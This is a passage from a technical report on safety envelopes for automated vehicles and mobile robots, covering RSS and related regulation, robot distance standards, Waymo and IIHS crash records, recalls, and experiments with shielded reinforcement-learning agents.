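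RSS offers one answer to the first objection by defining when a car has caused a collision and limiting what the car must allow for. The UN discussions took another direction. According to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks UN vehicle rules, the engineering association SAE proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers analyse the root cause of every collision during approval testing and show that they have fixed whatever in the system contributed to it. For collisions after deployment, the proposal refers to the law of the country where they happen. An investigator can consider factors that are not in a formula, such as whether the car should have slowed down earlier, but two investigators may disagree.

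Another proposal from May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would set a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, a number familiar from RSS, in an annex to the global regulation. The number applies to the automated vehicle's own fallback and is not an assumption about other road users.

The benchmark may become more precise. A new UN working group meets for the first time in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. Its agenda includes assessments of the competent and careful driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and its final proposals are due by January 2029. China has announced a national regulation based on the global text but with more detailed provisions, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*. The announcement did not mention RSS.

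The EU has had its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles since 2022, and amended them in 2026 to cover automated parking. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the rules combine performance requirements and tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates the absence of unreasonable risk. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2021) objected to the fixed times to collision that an early draft set for lane changes and intersections. Time to collision assumes that both cars keep their current speeds, whereas an RSS distance allows for the car ahead braking. If one car follows another at the same speed, their time to collision is infinite even when they are 2 metres apart, but RSS would require 83 metres at 30 metres per second.

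In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act itself sets no following distances or bounds on vehicle behaviour. In 2025, the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the new UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads.

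American law would suit a formula better in one respect. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so federal vehicle standards must be objective and measurable, and the UN rules do not change this. An RSS distance is measurable once someone has set the values in its formula, but worn brakes and icy roads would make it hard to certify one set of values. California instead requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles are designed to obey traffic law except when breaking it makes people safer. This resembles the fifth RSS rule, which allows a car to cross a lane line to avoid a crash.

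The legal benchmark of a careful human driver and the RSS rules can give different results for the same car. Most people would consider a two-second gap at 30 metres per second careful, but it is 23 metres too short under RSS with the values used here. Under RSS, a car is not at fault if it drives straight on while a neighbouring car drifts into it, but it fails the legal benchmark if a careful driver would have braked and avoided the crash.

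### What companies use

Mobileye presents RSS as part of the driving policy in its SuperVision, Chauffeur and Drive systems, which range from supervised driving to driverless operation. Its current explanation of the rules gives the formula for following distance but not the values its cars use, so outsiders cannot calculate the distance those cars will keep.

NVIDIA introduced its Safety Force Field in 2019. Each road user has a safety procedure, such as driving straight and braking, and a claimed set, which is the region of space and time it is likely to occupy while carrying out that procedure. *Safety Force Field Workflow* shows a braking obstacle whose claimed set stretches along its path. If two road users' claimed sets overlap, they may reach the same place at the same moment, and they must act before that happens.

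NVIDIA's Safety Force Field software tests possible combinations of steering and acceleration. A sample in the *DriveWorks SDK Reference* displays each combination as a point, green if it meets all the constraints and red if it violates any. Two markers show the command before and after the software intervenes. The Safety Force Field therefore works as a shield. NVIDIA labels this release of the software for test and development only.

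Mobileye accused NVIDIA of imitation in an editorial, "Innovation Requires Originality", which it still lists among its publications on RSS. NVIDIA said that handling braking and steering together was an advantage over methods that handle them separately, as RSS does.

RSS and the Safety Force Field are closely related. When one car follows another, both reduce to comparing where the cars would stop, and Leung and colleagues described them as versions of a single game. They differ in what they let the cars do. RSS fixes a braking rate for each car and checks distances along and across the lane separately, while the Safety Force Field compares whole regions of space and time. The Safety Force Field also permits a shorter gap if the procedure it assumes for the front car is gentler than the hardest braking in RSS. The similarity did not lead to a common standard, since IEEE 2846 requires neither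 method.

Waymo developed NIEON, a model of a human driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict, and compares its own system with that model in dangerous situations. The model is a benchmark for testing, whereas a safety envelope restricts what the car may do at every moment, even when there is no conflict.

In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind such comparisons. They consider existing models, including RSS, too narrow to define good driving, and propose judging drivers by what road users expect of each other. They distinguish empirical expectations, about what people will do, from normative expectations, about what people ought to do. Four of the seven authors work at Waymo, and Favarò is the interim chair of the IEEE group.

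The behaviour bounds in RSS include both empirical and normative assumptions. The assumption that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared is largely empirical, and recordings support it for nearly all ordinary driving. RSS also assumes that nobody cuts in too closely, which is a norm that drivers often violate. Both assumptions have the same role in a proof, but only the first helps the car predict what is likely to happen.

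The paper opens with the death of Henry Bliss, who stepped off a New York streetcar in 1899 and was hit by a car that was passing close to it because a truck blocked the rest of the road. The driver broke no traffic law because the city had no traffic code yet. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues suggest that the driver could have expected passengers to step out and slowed down. RSS can require the same only if someone has first decided that passengers leaving a streetcar are reasonably foreseeable.

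### Walking speed in robot standards

The new UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation's expert groups concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future. Robots in factories, warehouses and hospitals come under machinery standards, which include a much older rule for keeping people at a distance.

ISO 13855, whose current edition dates from 2024, determines how far a light curtain or scanner must be from a dangerous machine. The core of the calculation is

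S = K·T,

where K is the speed at which a person approaches and T is the time from detecting the person until the machine has stopped. The standard sets K at 1.6 metres per second for a person walking and 2 for a hand reaching in at close range. It then adds an allowance for how far someone can reach before the sensor notices them. A machine that needs half a second to stop must therefore be at least 80 centimetres from the sensor, plus the allowance.

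The K·T term in ISO 13855 matches the human part of the passive-safety formula. In the robot proofs, a person moving at up to V can cover V·(ε + (v + A·ε)/b) while the robot responds and brakes. V corresponds to the approach speed K, and the expression in brackets is the stopping time T. The passive-safety distance also includes the robot's own stopping distance, which ISO 13855 does not need because a fixed machine does not travel toward the person.

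ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robot arms that work beside people, sums the distance the person walks, the distance the robot moves before it reacts and the distance it needs to stop, then adds margins for reach and measurement error. Engineers arrived at nearly the same condition as the theorem's without using a theorem prover. The theorem also guarantees that the condition is enough however often the robot makes a new decision and however the person changes direction.

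For the robot in the worked example, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second gives a passive-safety distance of 2.36 metres, including 0.60 metres for the robot's own movement. If the robot treated a door frame as a person, then at a doorway with 25 centimetres of clearance it could accelerate only while moving slower than about 5 centimetres per second. A warehouse truck with the same rule could barely get through doorways.

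ISO 3691-4 (2023), the standard for driverless industrial trucks, is more lenient in this respect. Manufacturers test whether a truck detects people by placing cylinders in its path, an upright one the width of a leg and a larger one lying on the floor. The cylinders do not move, so a truck can pass with a detection range that covers only its own stopping distance. This is static safety, as defined in the robot proofs. If the robot in the example relied on a detection range of 0.60 metres and someone walked toward it at 1.6 metres per second, they would collide after about a quarter of a second, even if the robot braked at once. The robot would still be moving at about 0.76 metres per second.

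Manufacturers of other mobile robots decide more for themselves. ISO 13482 for personal care robots (2014) and the American R15.08 series for industrial mobile robots (2020 and 2023) rely heavily on a risk assessment, in which the manufacturer or the company installing the robot judges what speeds and distances are safe in a given place. A designer can use the recognised value of 1.6 metres per second from ISO 13855 for V, but that is a walking speed. The IEEE review found joggers moving at up to 4 metres per second, and the same robot would need a distance of 5 metres for them.

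## Crash and incident records of deployed fleets

Most companies that run robotaxis or delivery robots do not publish a formal safety envelope. Mobileye publishes only its formulas, and Waymo, which runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, does not publish even those. Researchers therefore cannot use crash records to test the proofs, only the assumptions about people, because the records show how drivers, riders and pedestrians behave around machines that usually brake early and give way.

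### Crashes and miles

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, and the company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of 1,023. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the numbers are about 3 and 58.

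These counts include every crash, whoever caused it. The table gives the injury crashes for the most common types.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Two vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
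| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes stand out. They make up about a sixth of the expected injury crashes but nearly half of Waymo's.

Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that are not reported to police, which makes the reductions larger. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The reduction in rear-end crashes would be only about 23 per cent instead of 48, if underreporting is the same for every crash type. Some correction is fair, because operators have to report every alleged injury and human drivers often report nothing.

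IIHS, the insurers' research institute, checked Waymo's record independently. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) uses reports of automated-vehicle crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix but only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and there was no reduction in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

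### Struck from behind and struck while stopped

The Waymo car was stationary in 28 of those 64 crashes. Passive safety guarantees only that a robot is at rest when a collision occurs, so under that standard all 28 would be attributed to the other party. In the other 36 crashes the car was moving, which passive safety allows only if someone exceeded an assumed limit.

Teoh and colleagues also separated two-vehicle rear-end crashes by whether the Waymo car struck the other vehicle or was struck. Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91 per cent below that of human drivers. They were rear-ended 13 times, a rate 40 per cent below that of human drivers, but the second figure is uncertain because its 95 per cent interval runs from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

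*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's review of 1,493 crashes across all American operators from July 2021 to June 2025. Cars with no safety driver on board were in 262 rear-end crashes, and were the car in front in 256 of them. In another 163 crashes, someone reversed into a driverless car. Across all crash types, the automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 per cent of the crashes with the system engaged.

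The federal data give little support to the explanation that the rear-end crashes happen because automated cars brake abruptly and surprise the driver behind. Of the driverless cars that another driver hit from behind, 78 per cent had already stopped, 13 per cent were moving at a steady lower speed, and only 9 per cent were slowing down.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the same kind of federal reports with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. In other types of crash, driverless cars were stationary unusually often, for example in 65 per cent of same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6 per cent for human-driven vehicles. In rear-end crashes, however, they were stationary slightly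 less often than human-driven vehicles, so Jang found no sign that unusual stopping leads to these crashes.

These figures give a rough estimate of how often other drivers run into Waymo's cars from behind. Every two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking and one struck vehicle, so the human driver would be the one struck in about half of the 169 expected injury crashes, or 85. If other drivers were at the back in 98 per cent of Waymo's 88 crashes, as in the federal data on driverless cars, they ran into Waymo cars about 86 times. On this estimate, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind about as often as they hit anyone else, and Waymo's whole advantage in rear-end injury crashes comes from seldom running into others.

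This is roughly what a safety envelope can achieve, because an automated car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but cannot make the driver behind do the same. In an early Waymo study with a similar result, engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the simulated car avoided or mitigated every crash except when another vehicle struck it from behind.

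Crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped automated vehicle can be severe. In June 2026 an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to a federal crash report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In November 2026 a speeding car hit one of two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection in Phoenix. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

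In September 2025 a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after running into the back of a moving Waymo car. According to the company's account, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the car was signalling a right turn and slowing for a pedestrian on the pavement when the motorcycle hit its rear corner, and the rider fell into the road. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reports that the driver of a second car involved in the crash fled.

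The definitions of fault lead to different conclusions here. Because the Waymo car was moving, it would be free of fault under passive safety only if the rider exceeded the assumed top speed. Under passive orientation safety, a robot with only forward-facing sensors would not be at fault, because the motorcycle came from behind. Under RSS, the rider would be at fault for following too closely if the car braked within its limit.

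### Who writes the record

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for crash-rate comparisons. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the IIHS study, but outsiders cannot calculate its crash rate. IIHS therefore warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

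Reporting rules also differ. Until June 2025, operators had to report any physical contact, whereas American drivers usually have to report only injuries or damage above a threshold. IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes and judged 78 per cent of them too minor for an ordinary driver to report. Exposure differs too. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and 31 of its 64 cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in how often crashes injure someone.

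The operator also writes the description of each crash. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle struck the other, based only on the points of contact. In 26 crashes, the coded contact points identified the automated car as the striking vehicle, but the model did so in only 7 of them. The wording had led it to treat the automated car as the victim. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description did not mention the airbag.

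Jang therefore calculated the rear-end ratio from the coded contact points. Teoh and colleagues took the roles from the written descriptions, so their figure of 91 per cent may overstate the reduction in striking others. They also judged from the descriptions that Waymo's car was the main contributor in 5 of its 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more. Waymo does not publish who was at fault, which it regards as a legal question.

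### Assumptions that failed

Recall reports are often more informative than crash reports, because the company has to describe the defect. Two early recalls involved vehicles that moved in an unexpected way.

In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco, and the company recalled 300 cars. The car had detected both halves of the bus. When the rear half hid the front half, the software kept predicting the bus's motion from the front, so the car braked too late when the rear slowed down. A distance rule based on the position and speed of the rear, which the car had perceived correctly, would not have needed that prediction.

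In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backward, at an angle to the lane, and Waymo's software predicted its path incorrectly. Waymo recalled 444 cars. The crashes were another failure of prediction, but RSS would also have had difficulty, because it assumes that vehicles follow lanes or known routes.

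A recall in November 2026 resembles the Cruise case. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly blocked its view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company recalled 4,488 vehicles because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car had apparently recognized the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A distance rule does not cover this failure, because the officer's signal changes who has priority, and RSS assumes that priority is already settled.

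The collision most relevant to the proofs happened near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026, when a nine-year-old ran into the road from behind a tall SUV. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), its car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 (about 27 to under 10 kilometres per hour) before hitting the child. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, reports minor injuries and has not yet determined the cause.

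If Waymo's account is right, perception worked and the car braked hard, but the assumption implicit in its speed, that nobody would run out from behind the SUV, was wrong. If the car had braked equally hard from the same point at 25 kilometres per hour instead of 27, it would have stopped before reaching the child, because the square root of 27² − 10² is about 25.

The earlier RSS rule for children behind parked cars would have kept the car below 10 kilometres per hour if it passed within two metres of the SUV. Under the later version of RSS, the car would not be to blame unless someone had set stricter assumptions for streets near schools. Waymo instead compared its car with its model of an attentive human driver, who it said would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. That comparison starts the modelled driver at the car's speed, although a careful driver outside a school might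 have been going more slowly.

### Harm from standing still

When an automated car cannot handle a situation, it usually falls back on slowing down, pulling over if possible, and stopping with its hazard lights on. Engineers call this stopped state a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of problems caused by this fallback.

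Robotaxis can cause harm without hitting anyone, by stopping where they block traffic or emergency crews. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In 2024, several in Austin pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, and it obstructed an ambulance crew until responders moved it by hand.

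Passive safety has the same gap, as Maček and colleagues' example of a robot on a railway track shows. Passive friendly safety would not close the gap in these cases, because it only guarantees the ambulance enough room to stop, and the crew needs to get past.

Moving after a stop can cause more harm than staying put. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Its software had misjudged where she was, so a fallback meant to reduce risk added to her injuries. Cruise ended its driverless service that month. Choosing the right fallback depends on perception, even when the only options are to stay put or pull over.

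Pavement robots have no public record comparable to Waymo's, so the evidence consists of individual incidents. In a 2025 case from Tandon and colleagues, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and blocked a fire truck. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a wheelchair user in Pittsburgh, reported that a delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp and left her stranded in the road as the traffic lights changed. That robot was stationary and touched nobody, so it would satisfy all four definitions of safety in the robot proofs.

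A video from West Hollywood in September 2025 appears to show a delivery robot move in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stop, and the two then collide. Under passive safety, the man would be responsible for the collision if the robot had come to rest. Passive friendly safety would have required the robot to leave him room to react and brake. That requirement matters more on pavements than on roads, because pavements have no lanes and people on them may be unable to step aside.

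### People who take advantage

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), Adam Millard-Ball argues that people will exploit cars that always yield. He treats a street crossing as a game of chicken in which the pedestrian and the driver both want to go first, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian. Pedestrians often wait even where they have priority, because the driver may be drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop.

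The argument can be put in one inequality. Suppose that crossing now saves the pedestrian an amount t, that a collision would cost h, and that the car fails to stop with probability p. Crossing pays if

p·h < t.

With human drivers, p is large enough to keep most people on the kerb because h is so large. If everyone knows that an automated car will stop, p is close to zero and people will cross even to save a few seconds. Millard-Ball concludes that automated cars may be slow in places with many pedestrians. Cities might respond by giving streets over to pedestrians or by fencing them off from traffic, and some people might prefer to keep driving themselves.

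Some people have used an automated car's caution against its passengers. In 2024 a woman in San Francisco reported that two men had stood in front of her Waymo car and asked for her phone number while it waited for them to move. With a human driver, the men would have had to consider that the car might reverse or edge forward.

Crash records cannot establish how often pedestrians step out in front of robotaxis, because nobody files a report when the car stops in time. Waymo's 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected, are consistent both with pedestrians behaving as they always have and with pedestrians stepping out more often in front of cars that nearly always stop. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to record how often people step out in front of robotaxis and human-driven cars on the same streets.

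The argument also affects the behaviour bounds. Researchers measured most of them around human drivers, whom people have some reason to fear. If the good record of automated cars helps make people bolder around them, a bound that holds today may fail later.

### More assertive driving

An operator can reduce obstruction and exploitation by making its cars wait less. In 2025 a Waymo manager told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been making its cars more assertive because too much caution disrupted traffic in busy cities. Some of the later recalls concern cars that went ahead when they should have waited or stayed out.

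In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions in the same passage that Waymo had designed its system to avoid impeding vehicles such as public and school buses, which suggests that the cars moved off partly to get out of the way. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars after further incidents, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

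A distance rule would not have prevented this failure. The law requires drivers to wait for a school bus because a child they can't yet see may appear, so a car can be a safe distance from everyone it sees and still be wrong to move.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In November, California barred the company's cars from the state's freeways after a series of such incidents. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall over closed lanes, but was still working on a remedy. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

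Severe crashes did not become more frequent during these changes. Waymo's first 71.1 million miles, completed in early 2025, included 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026 the total had reached 79, so the next 200 million miles added 45, or 0.22 per million, less than half the earlier rate. Waymo also expanded into new cities and updated its software many times in that period, so the figures do not isolate the effect of assertiveness. They also cover only surface streets, and a car that passes a school bus too early usually does not appear in them.

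## Experiments with learned agents inside an envelope

Researchers have tested shields around neural networks mainly with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a reward for each, and gradually adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to earn more reward.

### Why the rules stayed outside the learned part

RSS grew out of work on reinforcement learning. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua considered whether a car could learn to avoid accidents if it received a large penalty for each one. They concluded that accidents are too rare for this to work.

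Suppose an ordinary trip earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a policy causes an accident with probability p per trip. For accidents to noticeably affect the average reward, the penalty r for an accident must be at least about 1/p. The variance of the reward is then roughly p·r², which is also at least about 1/p. With one accident per million trips, both the penalty and the variance are about a million. A developer would need about 100 million trips to estimate the policy's average reward with a standard error of 0.1, and learning requires many such estimates.

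They therefore divided the planner in two. The learned part chooses "desires", such as a target speed, a position across the lanes, and which nearby cars to let go first. The other part is ordinary software that turns these desires into a path and rules out any path that breaks a hard safety constraint. The 2017 RSS paper kept this division. Its learned part estimates the long-term value of each manoeuvre, and the RSS rules determine which manoeuvres the car may carry out.

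Some researchers still put safety into the reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses RSS to calculate a risk term for the reward, and sets the penalty for a collision at 0.5 + 0.5·v/v_max. The penalty at a standstill is therefore half the penalty at top speed, which encourages the agent to brake even when it can no longer avoid the crash. This resembles passive safety, but a penalty can only discourage unsafe actions, not rule them out.

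### Three ways to attach an envelope

For a guarantee, the envelope has to come between the agent and the vehicle. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, screened 620 papers and found 47 with methods meant to guarantee safety both during training and afterwards. They sort these methods into three groups:

- Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses.
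- Replacement lets the agent choose freely and substitutes a safe action for an unsafe one. The substitute can be a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a random safe action.
- Projection moves an unsafe action to the nearest safe one.

The methods lead to different behaviour even with the same envelope. Suppose an agent accelerates with probability 0.5, holds its speed with probability 0.3 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the envelope forbids accelerating. The table shows what the car then does under each method.

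| Method | Holds its speed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Replacement by braking | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Projection | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Masking keeps the agent's ranking of the safe actions, but the shield has to check every action in advance, which is easy with three actions but hard with a continuous range of steering angles. Replacement by a fixed fallback needs only one action known to be safe. Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, but it requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and small rounding errors can leave that problem without a solution.

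The guarantee is the same in all three cases. It rests on the kind of induction used for RSS, so every permitted action must leave the agent with another safe action. The check must also use a model that covers everything the real surroundings can do. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and Platzer used a test proved in differential dynamic logic to mask the actions of an agent that controlled a car's following distance. They added a monitor to detect when the surroundings stopped behaving as the model assumed.

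### One decision under RSS

In the earlier example, a car follows another at 30 metres per second. The safe distance is 83 metres and the gap is 85 metres. A learned planner chooses every tenth of a second whether to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, hold its speed, or brake at 4. Its reward favours speed, so it requests acceleration.

Both cars are in the same lane, so the shield checks only the distance along it. It assumes that the front car will brake at 8 metres per second squared for the next tenth of a second. The front car would then be travelling at 29.2 metres per second and the ego vehicle at 30.3. The gap would shrink by only about 5 centimetres, but the safe distance at these speeds is 88.6 metres, which is more than the remaining gap, so the shield rejects the request.

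Holding the speed also fails, because it would require a distance of 86.1 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² lowers the required distance to 82.8 metres and passes. A replacement shield therefore imposes the proper response and brakes at 4 m/s². A projection shield instead selects the passing action closest to the request, which is braking at only about 1.4 m/s².

A tenth of a second later, if the front car has kept its speed after all, the ego vehicle may hold its own speed but still must not accelerate. A planner that keeps requesting acceleration will therefore stay near the limit while the shield repeatedly brakes.

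### Lane changes in recorded traffic

The most informative driving experiment is in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff. They used about five hours of highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. For each task, they replaced one vehicle in a recording with the agent, which had about 12 seconds to reach the real driver's final position.

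The agent could change lanes to the left or right, carry on, or hand over to a proved cruise control. For each option, the shield calculated a path of up to 2.7 seconds ending in an emergency stop. It masked any option whose path might overlap with an area that the surrounding vehicles could reach within physical limits and traffic rules. If no option was left, the cruise control took over.

The researchers trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier moments. They tested both on recordings they had not used for training.

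| Training | Test | Network | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No shield | Without memory | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| No shield | No shield | With memory | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Shield | Shield | Without memory | 0 | 75.4% |
| Shield | Shield | With memory | 0 | 87.5% |
| No shield | Shield | Both | 0 | about 87% |
| Shield | No shield | Without memory | 27% | 62% less often than without any shield |
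| Shield | No shield | With memory | 23% | 25% less often than without any shield |

No agent caused a collision when tested with the shield. This result excludes collisions that the researchers attributed to others, such as when a recorded vehicle ran into the agent from behind. The exclusion is reasonable because recorded vehicles cannot brake in response to the agent, but it leaves out the most important remaining risk, since driverless cars in the American federal data were struck from behind far more often than they struck others. Krasowski and colleagues note in their survey that researchers often weaken safety in this way to "legal or passive safety", which does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others.

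The agents also missed more of their goals with the shield, between 12 and 25 per cent compared with 3 to 5 per cent without it. They still drove at nearly the same average speed as the human drivers, but in dense traffic the areas that other vehicles might reach left them little free space. A driver who expects others to make room can use gaps that this shield rules out.

The agents missed goals even though the assumed bounds were generous. The researchers calculated safe distances using a reaction time of 0.32 seconds and braking of 11.5 metres per second squared for both cars. At 30 metres per second, this permits a gap of 9.6 metres, compared with 83 under RSS with the values used in this report. If the rear car could brake at only 8.2, like the old Honda Civic in Weast's list, it would need about 25 metres. Stricter bounds would probably have made the agents miss more goals.

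Training with the shield took a third as many steps as training without it, because the agent did not spend steps on actions that lead to crashes. But each step took 49 times as long, mostly because the shield had to calculate and check every possible path, so training took about 16 times as long overall. Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, later built a similar safety layer for lane changes and intersections in cities.

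### What an agent learns behind a shield

The last two rows of the table show how much an agent can depend on its shield. Agents trained with a shield collided in about a quarter of the tests after the researchers removed it, while agents that never had one collided in about 1 per cent. The shielded agents had never been in a dangerous situation during training, so they had not learned how to get out of one.

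This matters when a shield fails, is switched off, or has wrong information, for example because a sensor has missed a pedestrian. With wrong information, the shield lets unsafe actions through, and the agent has learned little about avoiding them itself. The experiment suggests that developers who train in simulation could add the shield after training instead. Agents trained without the shield but tested with it had no collisions and reached their goals as often as the best agent trained with it. They would presumably also drive better if the shield failed.

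Another option is to penalise the agent each time the shield intervenes. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested this in their survey's benchmark on two tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a simulated drone stable. They ran each of five learning algorithms ten times. Every shielded agent stayed safe throughout, while the unshielded ones still broke the limits after they had finished learning. On the drone task, agents with the penalty needed the fewest interventions and earned the highest reward, even more than the average unshielded agent.

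Neither task involves other people, so the benchmark doesn't show that the penalty would work in traffic. A car could also avoid the penalty by staying so far from everyone that the shield never has to act. In the benchmark, replacement earned more reward on average than masking or projection. Projection puts the agent on the border of the safe region, where the next set of safe actions is often small, and a few unsafe requests in a row can shrink it further.

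Some researchers regard driving near the envelope's border as an advantage. In the traffic simulations of *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shield sharply reduced collisions but often let vehicles come closer together. The paper interprets this as a sign that the shield intervenes selectively instead of imposing large gaps everywhere.

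That interpretation is right as long as the bounds hold. A car that keeps exactly the required distance has no room to spare if the front car brakes harder than assumed. A human driver who keeps more than the minimum distance has some protection against this. Rewarding an agent for speed encourages it to give up that protection, unless its designers add a margin to the envelope.

### Old information and the cost of caution

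A shield also needs the current positions of other people, but sensing and computation delay this information. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), develops shields that remain safe despite the delay. Such a shield permits only actions that are safe for every position the other party could have reached since the last observation.

In the simplest test, a robot collected treasure in a small grid world while a child chased it. With a shield that limited its choices in advance (masking), the robot collected about 50 treasures in 2,000 steps when the information was current and 30 when it was three steps old. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves, the robot's score fell from about 43 with current information to 27 with the longest delay, and the shield's interventions rose from 91 to 122 per game. Masking earned more than replacement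 here but less in the drone benchmark, so the best method seems to depend on the task.

Cano Córdoba then tested the shields in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without signs or lights, and the shield could not rely on the other car to give way. The shield's information was up to 1.5 seconds old. In that time, a car that can accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared could end up anywhere within a 4.5-metre stretch, at any speed within a range of 6 metres per second. The shield braked earlier and for longer as the delay grew. It often switched on and off several times during one approach because it was designed for a worst case that did not happen.

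The shields prevented all collisions in the scenarios tested, although the car occasionally reached states for which the shield had no safe action. The shield's model of the road was coarse, with distances in steps of 2 metres. The shielded driver was CARLA's standard one, altered to be more reckless, so the experiment doesn't show how a learned agent would adapt.

The second CARLA scenario involved pedestrians at a crosswalk. The shield was built on the assumption that they move at no more than 2 metres per second, which is slower than jogging pace. A state counted as unsafe only if the car was within 5 metres of the pedestrian and moving faster than 2 metres per second. A car that hit someone at less than 2 metres per second would have satisfied the specification but violated passive safety.

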